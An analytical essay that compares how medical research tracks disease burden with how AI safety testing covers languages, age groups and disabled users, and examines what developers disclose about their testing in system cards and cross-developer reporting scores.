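Dollars per DALY describe a pattern but don't show whether research would increase if burden did. Evans, Shim and Ioannidis (2014), in *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, came closer to showing this. They matched 3.8 million medical articles to 111 conditions and examined how the number of articles on a condition varied with its burden in the previous year and with the size of the market for treating it. They estimated the market by multiplying each country's DALYs by its income per person and adding up the results. By this method, 10 million DALYs in countries with an average income of $40,000 make a market of $400 billion, and the same burden at $2,000 makes a market of $20 billion.

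Global disease burden explained none of the distribution of articles. An extra 10 million DALYs was associated with 5.1 per cent fewer articles, but the confidence interval ran from 10.7 per cent fewer to 1 per cent more. Evans and colleagues call the relationship negative and significant in their abstract, but most of their estimates don't support this. In their discussion they say there is "no relationship", which is the safer reading. By contrast, an extra $10 billion in market size was associated with 3.6 per cent more articles and 5.2 per cent more clinical trials.

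Evans and colleagues put burden and market into the same regression, so their result for burden compares conditions with equal markets. If one of two such conditions has a greater burden, its patients must on average be poorer. The study therefore found that extra burden attracts no extra research when the people who bear it have little money. The market effect is also less certain than the overall estimate suggests. When the researchers compared conditions only within broad categories, such as one cancer with another, the effect shrank to 1.3 per cent and could have been due to chance. Most of it came from differences between categories such as cancer and diarrhoea, which differ in many ways besides their markets.

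Within countries, conditions with a higher burden did get more research. An extra 10 million DALYs from a condition was associated with 73.9 per cent more articles by that country's own researchers, or about 6 per cent more per million DALYs. The association was stronger for clinical trials, though with a very wide margin of error. Evans and colleagues conclude that market forces are probably not the root cause of the global imbalance. Researchers mostly study the diseases around them, and most researchers work in rich countries, which would be enough to leave malaria short of research even if market size had no influence.

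Evans and colleagues had burden data for only 2002 and 2004, and acknowledge that this is too little change to establish cause. An article published in 2005 also usually reports work that began before 2004. Research can also reduce burden. A successful vaccine leaves many articles and few DALYs, which would make burden seem to attract less research than it does.

*Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public funding withdrawal* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025) covers a much longer period, linking 8.6 million articles from 1999 to 2021 to 16 categories of disease. It measures the gap between research and disease burden with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when every category's share of research equals its share of burden and grows as the shares move apart.

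The gap between shares of research and shares of disease burden halved between 1999 and 2019 because the burden of infections and of conditions around birth declined, while the distribution of research barely changed. Recalculating the gap with research shares held at their 1999 values gave almost exactly the same fall, but with burden shares held at their 1999 values, the gap didn't shrink. Allowing research up to ten years to respond made no difference. A gap can therefore close without funders doing anything about it. The coverage gap in AI testing could mislead in the same way, since it would shrink if Kiswahili speakers stopped using a model that served them badly.

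This calculation shows which set of shares changed, but not what would have happened if the research had been different. Earlier studies may well have produced the vaccines and treatments that reduced the burden of infections.

COVID-19 was an exception. The category that includes it rose from 3 per cent of disease-specific research in 2019 to between 12 and 14 per cent in the next two years, while the category's share of disease burden rose from about 8 to 16 per cent. Research can evidently change direction within months, at least when a disease threatens the countries that fund most of it.

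Schmallenbach and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the US withdrew public money from research led by scientists abroad. In the simulation, the gap after five years was 25 per cent wider than it would have been with the money. Sub-Saharan Africa is the most exposed region, since US public money supported 41 per cent of its articles on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections.

### How strongly new drugs follow the market

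A good drug creates its own market, so a correlation between sales and new drugs doesn't prove that large markets attract research. To test whether they do, economists need a change in market size that research didn't cause. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2003) used the changing age structure of the US population. They worked out how much people of each age use each category of drug, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how the potential market changed as age groups grew or shrank. When a large generation moves from its thirties into its fifties, for example, the potential market for heart drugs grows even if no one has invented a better one.

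In simplified form, their equation is

log(new drugs) = α × log(potential market) + category effect + period effect

α is the elasticity, the percentage change in new drugs that goes with a 1 per cent change in the market. The category effect accounts for lasting differences between types of drug, for example because some diseases are harder to treat. The period effect accounts for anything that affects all categories at once, such as a change in how fast regulators approve drugs.

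Acemoglu and Linn initially found that a 1 per cent larger market led to 4 to 6 per cent more new drugs, including generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. Their revision three months later (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) put the increase at 7 to 10 per cent for all drugs and about 5 per cent for non-generic ones. The non-generic drugs responded to the size of the market five years ahead, which is consistent with companies planning for predictable population ageing.

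Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues estimated a far smaller elasticity, about 0.25, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015). If a market grows by 10 per cent, an elasticity of 5 implies 61 per cent more new drugs, while 0.25 implies 2.4 per cent more.

Some of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. Acemoglu and Linn counted approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration, which can be for new versions of known substances even when the drugs aren't generic. Dubois and colleagues counted drugs with new active ingredients. These cost more to discover, so their number is likely to rise less when a market grows slightly.

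The teams also measured the market differently. Acemoglu and Linn used potential market size, based on age, while Dubois and colleagues used expected revenue. Suppose ageing adds 1 per cent to the potential market for heart drugs, and older people also start taking more of them, so expected revenue rises by 4 per cent. If companies respond with 1 per cent more drugs, the elasticity is 1 by the first measure and 0.25 by the second.

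Theory gives some reason to prefer the lower estimate for truly new medicines. In Acemoglu and Linn's simplest model, research spending grows in proportion to the market and discoveries grow in proportion to spending, so the elasticity is 1. In another version of their model, each extra dollar of research yields less than the one before. If doubling the spending produced only 19 per cent more drugs, the elasticity would be 0.25. An elasticity of 5 is hard to believe except for small changes in market size, because it would mean that doubling the market produced 32 times as many drugs.

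The difference between these elasticities matters a great deal for small markets. If the elasticity stayed the same over so wide a range, a market with a hundredth of the money would get a hundredth as many new drugs at an elasticity of 1, but about a third as many at 0.25. Tsoy's model of AI safety data falls between the two, with such a market getting a tenth as much data.

The demographic design provides strong evidence that market size affects which drugs companies develop, but weaker evidence that it affects how many they develop in total. A company that moves a team from antibiotics to heart drugs may develop more heart drugs and fewer antibiotics, so the estimated elasticity could be large even if the total number of new drugs never changed.

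### Geography, companies and academic rewards

Market size can't explain what researchers choose to study when they have nothing to sell. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues examined three possible influences on research topics, using articles from 2010 to 2014 on 134 diseases. Diseases that cause the greatest burden in rich countries had ten times as many articles per DALY as diseases found almost only in poorer countries.

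Geography accounts for much of this. High-income countries have 16 per cent of the world's people and 10 per cent of its disease burden, but produce close to 80 per cent of the articles. Only 3 per cent of their articles are about diseases found almost entirely in poorer countries, but these make up 58 per cent of all articles on those diseases. Low-income countries devote 36 per cent of their articles to the same diseases, but produce only 6 per cent of the articles on them. A modest change of priorities in rich countries would therefore add more articles on these diseases than a complete change in poor ones.

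Most of the money also stays in rich countries, even when it is meant for global health. Devex's *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions* reports that high-income countries supplied 66 per cent of global health research funding between 2007 and 2023. In the Commission's figures from the 1980s, rich countries spent $950 million on developing countries' health problems, but only $150 million of it reached those countries. This pattern does little to build up research in places where people tend to study local diseases, although a laboratory in London can do excellent work on malaria.

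To examine the influence of companies, Yegros-Yegros and colleagues looked at articles that 23 large drug firms had written or funded. The firms favoured the diseases of rich countries, as expected. More surprisingly, their priorities closely matched those of research as a whole, most of which public institutions carry out. If governments were filling the gaps left by the market, the two patterns should differ. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues suspect that companies are steering public research through the money they give to universities, but companies and public institutions may both be responding to the diseases of the countries they work in. Published articles also reveal little of what companies do in private. In late-stage clinical trials, however, Schmallenbach and colleagues found that research involving industry matched disease burden less well than other research.

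The third influence was academic reward. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found that work on the diseases of poor countries was at least as likely as other work to appear in the top quarter of journals, although many researchers suspect that prestigious journals turn it away. It received fewer citations, though. In middle-income countries, articles by purely domestic teams got fewer citations the more their subject was a disease of the poor, which gives researchers there a reason to study something else. Upper-middle-income countries publish 1.5 times as much on rich countries' diseases as their own disease burden would suggest, but China produces half of that group's articles, so the pattern may not hold in Brazil or South Africa. The study also examined the three influences separately. It cannot show how much of the tenfold difference each one causes, or whether any researcher has changed subject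 to gain citations.

### Whether spending should match burden

Most of these comparisons use burden as the yardstick for research. A funder who wants to prevent as much harm as possible would also ask what the research is likely to achieve. Suppose each doubling of research on a disease removes a fixed fraction of its burden. The best division of a budget then follows a simple rule:

spending on a disease ∝ its burden × the fraction that each doubling removes

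Under this rule, spending should be proportional to burden only if research is equally productive for every disease. Spending $10 per DALY on the 26 diseases, compared with $107 on average, would be right if research on those diseases were about a tenth as productive. Nobody has good figures for these fractions, and much of the argument about proportionality is a disagreement over them.

Chinnery, Bashevoy and colleagues (2018), in *National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) Health Technology Assessment (HTA) Programme research*, examined 363 projects worth just under £400 million in a British programme that tests treatments. Spending matched disease burden fairly well, with burden accounting for about 61 per cent of the variation across 21 health categories. But cancer caused 19 per cent of the burden and got 12 per cent of the money, while reproductive health and childbirth caused 1.5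 per cent and got 7 per cent. Chinnery and colleagues advise funders against aligning their budgets directly with DALYs, because some diseases have few treatments worth testing and others already have generous funders. Britain has large charities for cancer, heart disease and arthritis, for example, so a public programme can reasonably do less on each.

This is a good reason to judge funders together instead of one at a time, but Chinnery and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their further conclusion that no disease is being neglected. They cite an analysis of 64 British funders, including charities, in which cancer was the only one of the four most burdensome categories whose funding closely matched its burden. Charities had evidently not made up the difference for heart disease and musculoskeletal conditions such as arthritis.

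Research spending can also differ widely from disease burden where neither poverty nor distance can explain the gap. Viergever compared what the US National Institutes of Health spent on different cancers with the burden of each in the United States. Prostate cancer received $1,262 per DALY in 2011 and lung cancer $177. Lung cancer may have offered fewer promising leads, and less smoking would prevent much of it without any new discovery. Viergever also lists influences unrelated to need, including patient groups, media attention and researchers' preferences. We can't tell from spending figures alone which of these explanations apply.

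For poor countries, the most serious objection to proportional spending is that many patients lack medicines that already exist. Stevens notes that a drug for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, cost 30 cents per child per year, and that about 30 per cent of the world's people had no regular access to essential drugs. He adds that poor countries benefit from research done for rich ones, as they did with childhood vaccines and HIV drugs. Von Philipsborn and colleagues, who want more research on neglected diseases, agree that weak health systems would severely limit the benefit of any new drug. Where delivery is the obstacle, spending on health care may prevent more harm than spending on research.

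Spillovers from rich countries are weakest for diseases such as malaria, which almost no rich people get. Even for shared illnesses, a treatment that works in one place may fail in another. Evans and colleagues cite a 2011 trial of rapid fluids among African children with severe infections. Doctors had long recommended the fluids as emergency care, but they increased deaths in the short term. Nobody had known this because the treatment had become standard without such a trial where these children were treated.

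## Counts of which populations AI safety tests reach

Researchers study which populations AI safety tests reach by counting published papers and benchmarks (test sets that anyone can reuse), because nobody keeps a register of these tests like G-FINDER, the yearly survey of neglected-disease research. Their results therefore depend on where they looked and what they counted as one test. English dominates in all their counts, but the amount of testing found in other languages varies.

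### Counts by language

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) searched papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language processing. They read nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract and discarded 28 per cent as irrelevant, leaving a little over 200. Papers on English alone outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English.

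The growing lead doesn't prove the field became more English-centred, because the whole field grew. If English-only papers had risen from 6 to 100 and the others from 1 to 17 (invented figures), the lead would have grown from 5 to 83 while the English-only share stayed near 86 per cent.

The sampling rules could make English's share look too small or too large. Yong and colleagues chose ACL venues because they expected these to cover more languages than the big machine-learning conferences, so a wider search might have found an even larger share of English. But researchers study hate speech in many languages, and the keywords would miss a paper on Amharic hate speech if its abstract never mentions safety.

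Of the English-only papers, 50.6 per cent never name the language they study, while every paper on other languages does. Staff at a hospital in Lisbon who read one of these English-only papers could easily assume that its result holds for the model in every language.

Papers tend to cover other languages in large groups. Afrikaans appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages and so has little room to discuss what counts as a threat or an insult in each. Papers on a single language other than English were 46 per cent more likely than English-only papers to appear at a workshop. Yong and colleagues take this as a sign that such work is harder to get into prestigious conferences. But they didn't see the rejected papers, so they can't rule out that researchers sent more of this work to workshops.

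In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) examined which non-English languages safety researchers study. They searched Google Scholar in May 2025, added papers from two other sources, and ended up with 43 papers covering 111 languages. Chinese appeared in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, but Burmese, Tagalog and Nyanja appeared in only one each. Almost 90 per cent of the datasets included at least one of the world's best-resourced languages, and under 8 per cent included any language from the lowest of six resource classes. They omitted papers that focus on one language, so they probably missed some of the most detailed work. They also cite an earlier review of safety datasets, which found that 78.5 per cent of them were entirely in English.

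The lowest count comes from *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, an October 2026 audit by Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues at Microsoft Research India and the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar. They examined 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. Counting each dataset in each language as one entry, they found only about 25 entries on safety or toxicity, nearly all in better-resourced languages. The ten best-resourced languages had tests for a median of 14 out of 15 kinds of task, while the 160 least-resourced typically had tests for one to three.

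The figure of 25 must undercount multilingual safety tests, because MuTox, a speech toxicity benchmark in Mustafa and Wu's review, covers 30 languages and would supply 30 entries by itself. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for benchmarks of every kind, drawing their sample from literature searches, leaderboards and community repositories. Their result therefore mainly shows that general multilingual benchmarks contain very little safety testing. Good scores that a developer reports on such benchmarks in Hausa probably show nothing about safety in that language.

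Mustafa and Wu searched conferences, preprint servers and government and company reports for benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026. Of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 7 focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 capability benchmarks, which test whether a model can do something useful, such as answer questions about a text. They conclude that native data collection for these languages is better established in capability testing than in safety testing.

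Mustafa and Wu's choice of capability benchmarks weakens this comparison. They included these benchmarks as examples of method, and nearly all ten come from projects on the languages of Africa, India or Latin America. A random sample of capability benchmarks would almost certainly contain fewer focused on low-resource languages. The figure of 7 out of 27 is more informative, although two of the 27 are English-only benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu kept because other researchers widely use their methods.

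Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, made a much larger count that isn't limited to safety. They screened abstracts with an AI model, checked the results by hand, and excluded English benchmarks, which left 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024. English was still the most common language in the collection, presumably because so many multilingual tests include it.

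Wu and colleagues report that 61.4 per cent of the benchmarks were not translations, whereas Uppadhyay and colleagues found that 56 per cent of entries were translations from English. These figures can both be right because a benchmark translated into many languages counts as many entries. Suppose nine teams each write a test in their own language, and a tenth team translates an English test into 30 languages. Then 90 per cent of the benchmarks are native-authored, but 77 per cent of the entries are translations. The count by entry is a better guide to what speakers of a small language are likely to get.

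At least 40 per cent of the benchmarks came from China, India, Germany, the UK and the US. Of these, only China increased its share steadily, from 10.4 per cent in 2021 to 16.4 per cent in 2024. Wu and colleagues also estimate that the benchmarks cost more than $11 million, but they assumed that each example cost $0.10, so the estimate reflects only the number of examples, about 110 million. At the $0.50 a prompt that the TukaBench researchers paid, the same number would cost $55 million, while text scraped from a news site may cost almost nothing. The $11 million figure is therefore not a usable estimate of what the world spends on safety tests, which are also only some of the benchmarks counted.

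### Money, speakers and existing data

According to the economic models, which languages get tested could depend on how much money their speakers have, how many speakers there are, and how much text and testing material already exists. The best evidence on this is about language technology in general, so it applies only indirectly to safety tests.

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, devised a measure of how well a technology serves the whole world. Their data predate today's chatbots, but the measure makes explicit a choice that any count of coverage has to make. Each language has a utility, u, which is a system's score in that language divided by the best possible score. It also has a demand, d, which is its share of the world's need. Global utility is the sum over all languages of

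d × u, where d = n^τ ÷ (sum of n^τ over all languages)

Here n is the number of speakers, and τ is a number from 0 to 1 that the researcher chooses. Every speaker counts equally if τ is 1, while a τ of 0 gives every language the same weight, however few people speak it.

Suppose the world had two languages, one with 100 million speakers and a utility of 0.9, and one with 1 million speakers and a utility of 0.3. Global utility would be 0.89 if every speaker counted equally (τ = 1) and 0.60 if every language did (τ = 0). Neither version of demand depends on what the speakers can pay. The choice of τ changes which language to improve next. Blasi and colleagues found that a τ of 1 favours Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, while intermediate values favour languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, which have many speakers and poor language technology. The same formula could measure safety testing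 if u were the share of known failure classes tested in each language.

Blasi and colleagues then found that the approximate GDP associated with a language's users predicted the number of papers on that language with substantially smaller error than the number of users did. This matches Evans and colleagues' finding that medical articles follow the market for a treatment rather than the global burden of the disease. The two predictors are hard to separate, though, because languages with many users tend to have large economies behind them. Most academics who write about German also have no commercial interest in its speakers. Rich countries have more universities, so if researchers mostly study the languages around them, GDP would predict papers even without a commercial motive.

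In the same study, papers that covered more languages didn't get more citations, so a researcher who adds Yoruba to an English test does extra work without gaining more academic recognition.

The number of people who speak a language is a weak guide to how much effort developers put into it. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the language models on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained about 30 per cent of the variation in the number of models (both on a logarithmic scale). A language with ten times as many speakers had only about twice as many models. The other 70 per cent includes any effect of money, along with every other influence and errors in the counts.

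Some exceptions are hard to explain by demand or money. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models. The Sámi languages of northern Finland have far more models than expected for their number of speakers, which Occhini and colleagues attribute to European Union support for minority languages. Latin also has an unusually large number, although it has no native speakers. The distribution changes shape at about the 116th language, and nearly all the languages above that point have official status in a state or an international body.

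This suggests that institutions matter alongside markets, and the safety benchmarks give the idea some further support. Mustafa and Wu found that the languages with the most native-authored safety tests, including Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali, tended to be those with dedicated institutional investment. But all three are also among the world's largest languages, so these examples don't show whether a committed funder can make up for a small number of speakers. A safety benchmark for a much smaller language, such as Breton or Sámi, would be better evidence.

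Existing data also affect which languages get tested, sometimes by design. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) set out to choose African languages for future safety benchmarks on behalf of Masakhane, a research community for African languages. They graded languages by the text and tools available, the number of speakers, how well current models perform, and whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy. Except for Nigerian Pidgin, any language missing from FLORES-200, an existing collection of translated sentences, got the lowest grade. That left 58 candidates out of more than 2,000 African languages.

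This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it means testing the languages that models handle worst last. That may be acceptable for deliberate misuse, since a model that can barely write a language is unlikely to give usable instructions for a weapon in it. It is worse for ordinary users, such as a mother asking about her child's fever, because the model's poor grasp of their language can itself put them in danger.

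Occhini and colleagues report that economic and infrastructural conditions help predict how AI develops in a language, even after accounting for the language's existing resources. Money and existing data therefore both seem to matter, at least for language technology in general. Yong and colleagues have published their annotations, and Krasnodębska and colleagues have published their raw data, so it would take little new work to test whether GDP, number of speakers or available text best predicts the number of safety tests.

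### Testing compared with use

To measure a coverage gap, we also need to know who uses AI. Microsoft publishes the broadest estimates, which start from anonymised data from its own products and adjust for device access and phone use (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). The September 2026 edition of the estimates covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The figures below come from two other news reports on that edition, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) and a Thai-language report by RYT9 (2026).

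| | Share of working-age people using generative AI, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Global North | 28.8% |
| Japan | 24.7% |
| **World** | **18.8%** |
| Global South | 16.2% |
| Thailand | 13.4% |

People in richer countries generally use AI more, but the Global South has far more people. If Microsoft's averages weight countries by population, a world figure of 18.8 per cent implies that about 79 per cent of working-age people and about 68 per cent of AI users live in the Global South. Many of those users, however, use AI in English, Spanish or Chinese.

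Microsoft has to extrapolate from its own customers, and the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). An independent method gives a similar result for Singapore. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026) divides the estimated number of people who visited the websites of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini by the whole population. It puts Singapore at 63 per cent in January 2026, and the average at 28 per cent across the countries in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. This method leaves out people who reach a model through another company's product, such as a clinic's helpline, and who may not know which model they are using.

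A country can have low use per person but high total use. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude use in India was about a quarter of what the country's working-age population would suggest, while use in Singapore was 4.6 times the level its working-age population would suggest. Yet a later Anthropic report (2026) placed India among the five countries with the most Claude use overall. Total use is usually the better guide for deciding where to test, because it better reflects how many people an undiscovered failure could hurt.

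Figures by country don't record which language people use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English. In the review that Krasnodębska and colleagues cite, only 21.5 per cent of safety datasets include any language other than English. By these figures, the share of users who mainly use other languages is at least 28 percentage points higher than the share of datasets that include them. This is a rough estimate, because it treats a dataset of 100 prompts as equal to one of 100,000 and compares datasets from earlier years with users in 2026.

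The mismatch varies a lot between languages. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common languages on ChatGPT after English, but Portuguese ranks only tenth in Krasnodębska and colleagues' count of safety datasets, while Italian ranks third. Chinese ranks first in that count, but OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so ChatGPT use is a poor measure of how much Chinese speakers use AI.

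The clearest gaps are in languages that few safety researchers have studied and many people have recently begun to use. Among languages with at least a million active ChatGPT users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese grew fastest as a share of users between July 2023 and June 2026. Burmese appears in only one of the safety datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed. Mustafa and Wu found Central Asia largely absent from safety testing, and Uppadhyay and colleagues found almost no coverage of the region in multilingual benchmarks of any kind. A million users isn't a small market in the economic models' sense unless those users bring in very little money. Developers may also be testing these languages without publishing the results.

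How much people use AI also depends on how well the models work. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to better performance in Asian languages. A gap measured by current use will therefore understate the needs of people who speak languages the models handle badly.

### Age, disability and medical data

Language is the easiest trait to count because it is visible in the prompt. The writer's age, or whether they are blind, is much harder to determine from a prompt.

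Even the figures on AI use are incomplete for age. OpenAI leaves users under 18 out of its statistics, and Microsoft counts only people aged 15 to 64. No one could therefore calculate a coverage gap for young children or pensioners from these figures, even if every safety test recorded the age of its intended user. The gap matters for both groups because a child may believe a confident wrong answer that an adult would check, and an older person is more likely to ask about several medicines at once.

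Most tests also lack information about the people who write and label them. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that only 8 of their 51 benchmarks give details such as annotators' geographic origin, ethnicity or education, and only 17 disclose what annotators were paid. Without such details, a buyer can't tell whether a Hindi test reflects the Hindi of Delhi graduates or of farmers in Bihar. Such differences can affect results. Blasi and colleagues estimated that question-answering systems were about 10 per cent less useful to speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya.

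Disabled people often appear in safety tests as the targets of abuse. Toxicity is the most common subject in the papers that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, and one definition of it they quote includes insults about physical and mental disabilities. Such a test can show that a model doesn't mock blind people, but it wouldn't detect the model misreading the dose on a medicine bottle that a blind person has photographed. Of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, 34 test only written text, so they would also miss that failure, as well as any that arise when someone speaks to a model because they can't type or read.

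For medical AI, the source of the test data matters as much as the language. Wu and colleagues classified only 4.5 per cent of the benchmarks in their collection as health-related, or about 90 papers over four years for all languages other than English. News accounted for 17 per cent and social media for 13.3 per cent. Wu and colleagues say this is because public text is convenient to use and good specialised data is hard to get. Hospital records are private, and exam questions are easier to obtain but describe textbook patients.

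A health test in the right language can still represent the wrong patients. If a Tamil test takes its cases from one teaching hospital in Chennai, it covers people who can reach that hospital. A model could pass it but perform badly at a rural clinic, where patients arrive later in their illness and have fewer medical test results. A count by language would still list both places as covered.

### Testing that counts of papers miss

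The largest omission from all these counts is the testing that developers never publish. A company with hundreds of millions of users may well have run more safety prompts in Portuguese than every academic team combined, but outsiders can see only what developers choose to report.

Private testing could make the true coverage gap much smaller than the published one, but probably not for every language. Yong and colleagues observe that multilingual safety tests focus mostly on languages in which developers have already fine-tuned their models (trained them further after the initial training on text). If companies' unpublished tests follow the same pattern, they would cover Portuguese and Hindi better than Uzbek. A developer could easily settle this by publishing how many safety prompts it runs in each language, without revealing the prompts.

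Counts of international papers also miss research published in domestic venues. Blasi and colleagues point out that Japan's language-processing society published 396 papers at its 2020 conference alone. Surveys of international venues therefore probably exaggerate the dominance of English over languages with strong research communities. The exaggeration is likely to be much smaller for Burmese.

Finally, these surveys count each paper once, whether every developer runs its test on each new model or nobody uses it again. Ten papers can also all test for the same class of failure. Yong and colleagues found almost no multilingual work on privacy. A language could have a dozen toxicity tests and look well covered in any of these surveys, even though hardly anyone has published a test of whether a model will reveal a person's home address in that language.

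## What developers and evaluators disclose about their testing

Most of what outsiders know about developers' private tests comes from system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models. A system card may omit a language because nobody tested the model in it, or because the company did test it and kept the result private. Only the company knows which, so the omission doesn't prove that the language went untested.

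In a hypothetical example, a company's customers use 100 languages, and the company tests its model in 50 of them. The model does well in 35 and badly in 15. If the company publishes 28 of the good results and 3 of the bad ones, customers see no results for 69 languages. Of these, 50 are untested, 7 have good results and 12 have bad ones. A customer who assumes that a missing language is untested will usually be right, but the unpublished results are more likely to be bad than good. The published results also make the model look better than it is, because about 90 per cent of them are good, compared with 70 per cent of all the results.

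### The Fable 5.1 system card

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 has since replaced, describes its tests for everyday harms in some detail.

| Test | Run by | Languages | Groups of people | How results are split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests in 16 policy areas, harmful and harmless | Anthropic | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian | Not reported | One overall rate for each type of request |
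| Child safety, single requests | Anthropic | "All tested languages" | Children as possible victims; users' ages not reported | One rate for all languages |
| Suicide and self-harm, single requests | Anthropic | "All tested languages" | Not reported | One rate for all languages |
| Long conversations | Anthropic | Not reported | Not reported | By type of harm |
| Elections, 600 single requests | Anthropic | Not reported | Countries not reported | Harmful and harmless requests |
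| Questions that invite stereotypes | Anthropic | Not reported | People described by age, race, gender, disability and other traits | One set of scores for all traits |
| Attempts to defeat the cyber safeguards | Three outside firms | Not reported | Not applicable | By firm |

The seven named languages don't include Spanish or Portuguese, although both are heavily used on ChatGPT. Anthropic gives no reason for its choice. The number of speakers can't fully explain it, because the list includes Korean and Russian, which both have far fewer speakers than Spanish.

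Anthropic did break down its average to explain a change. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 96.34 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and the company attributes most of the difference to requests about illegal drugs. It could have used the same answers to calculate a rate for each of the seven languages, so the difficulty of measurement can't explain why those rates are missing. The company may not have expected anyone to ask for them.

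Reporting scores by language takes little space. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* lists general-knowledge test results by language. At the lowest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b scored 71.5 in Bengali and 79.5 in Italian. At the highest setting it scored 80.9 and 85.0, so the gap shrank from 8 points to about 4. That difference matters to anyone considering the lowest setting to save money when serving Bengali speakers. The test measures knowledge, not safety, but the same format would work for refusals or harmful answers.

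For the long conversations, Anthropic's policy experts wrote a description of the user's character and aims, and an older Claude model plays that user. Testing many situations this way takes few resources, but a test of how Fable 5.1 treats a frightened teenager in Lagos would depend on how well the older model imitates one.

The child safety tests mainly cover adults who might exploit children, for example by asking the model about grooming. They don't measure how the model treats children who use it. Anthropic restricts its own app to adults but allows other companies to build products for minors if they add safeguards, so the missing results matter most for those products. The stereotype test also covers age. One question asks whether a 78-year-old or a 22-year-old was forgetful, without giving evidence either way. A model passes if it says it can't tell, so the test doesn't measure how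 well it advises older users.

Outside firms tested the cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs sent more than 6,700. For the newer model, the contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a capabilities report by METR and testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. These examples suggest that Anthropic brings in outsiders mainly for risks that could become catastrophic. Outside testing makes sense for catastrophes that would affect everyone, but only the company itself checks for errors such as a wrong drug dose in a Hindi answer.

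### Reporting across developers

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared many developers in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They scored 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. Each was scored on seven subjects, including harmful content, privacy and differences in performance between groups of people. The scores were 0 for no mention of an evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret. The table shows some of the developers' averages.

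| Developer | Harmful or sensitive content | Differences between groups | Privacy | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| Cohere | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| BigScience | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
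| Mistral | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

Of these subjects, differences between groups are the most closely related to which populations testing covers. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the multilingual model BLOOM, and Cohere, which sells multilingual models, have the two highest scores. Developers whose product depends on working in many languages have a reason to publish how well it does so. Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models (models anyone can download), reported nothing on such differences, although it scored higher than OpenAI on harmful content. The averages cover releases up to the third quarter of 2025, so they are weak evidence about newer models such as Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

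Across all subjects, developers' own reporting averaged 0.77 and third parties' reporting averaged 2.64. In a statistical model that allowed for differences such as the year and the type of organisation, developers' odds of a higher score were between 9 and 106 times lower, depending on the subject. But part of the gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues gathered their sources. They found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a paper with nothing on privacy would rarely enter the privacy comparison, while a developer's report scored 0 for every subject it left out. The scores also measure only how fully a test is described, so a detailed account of a badly designed test can receive the top score.

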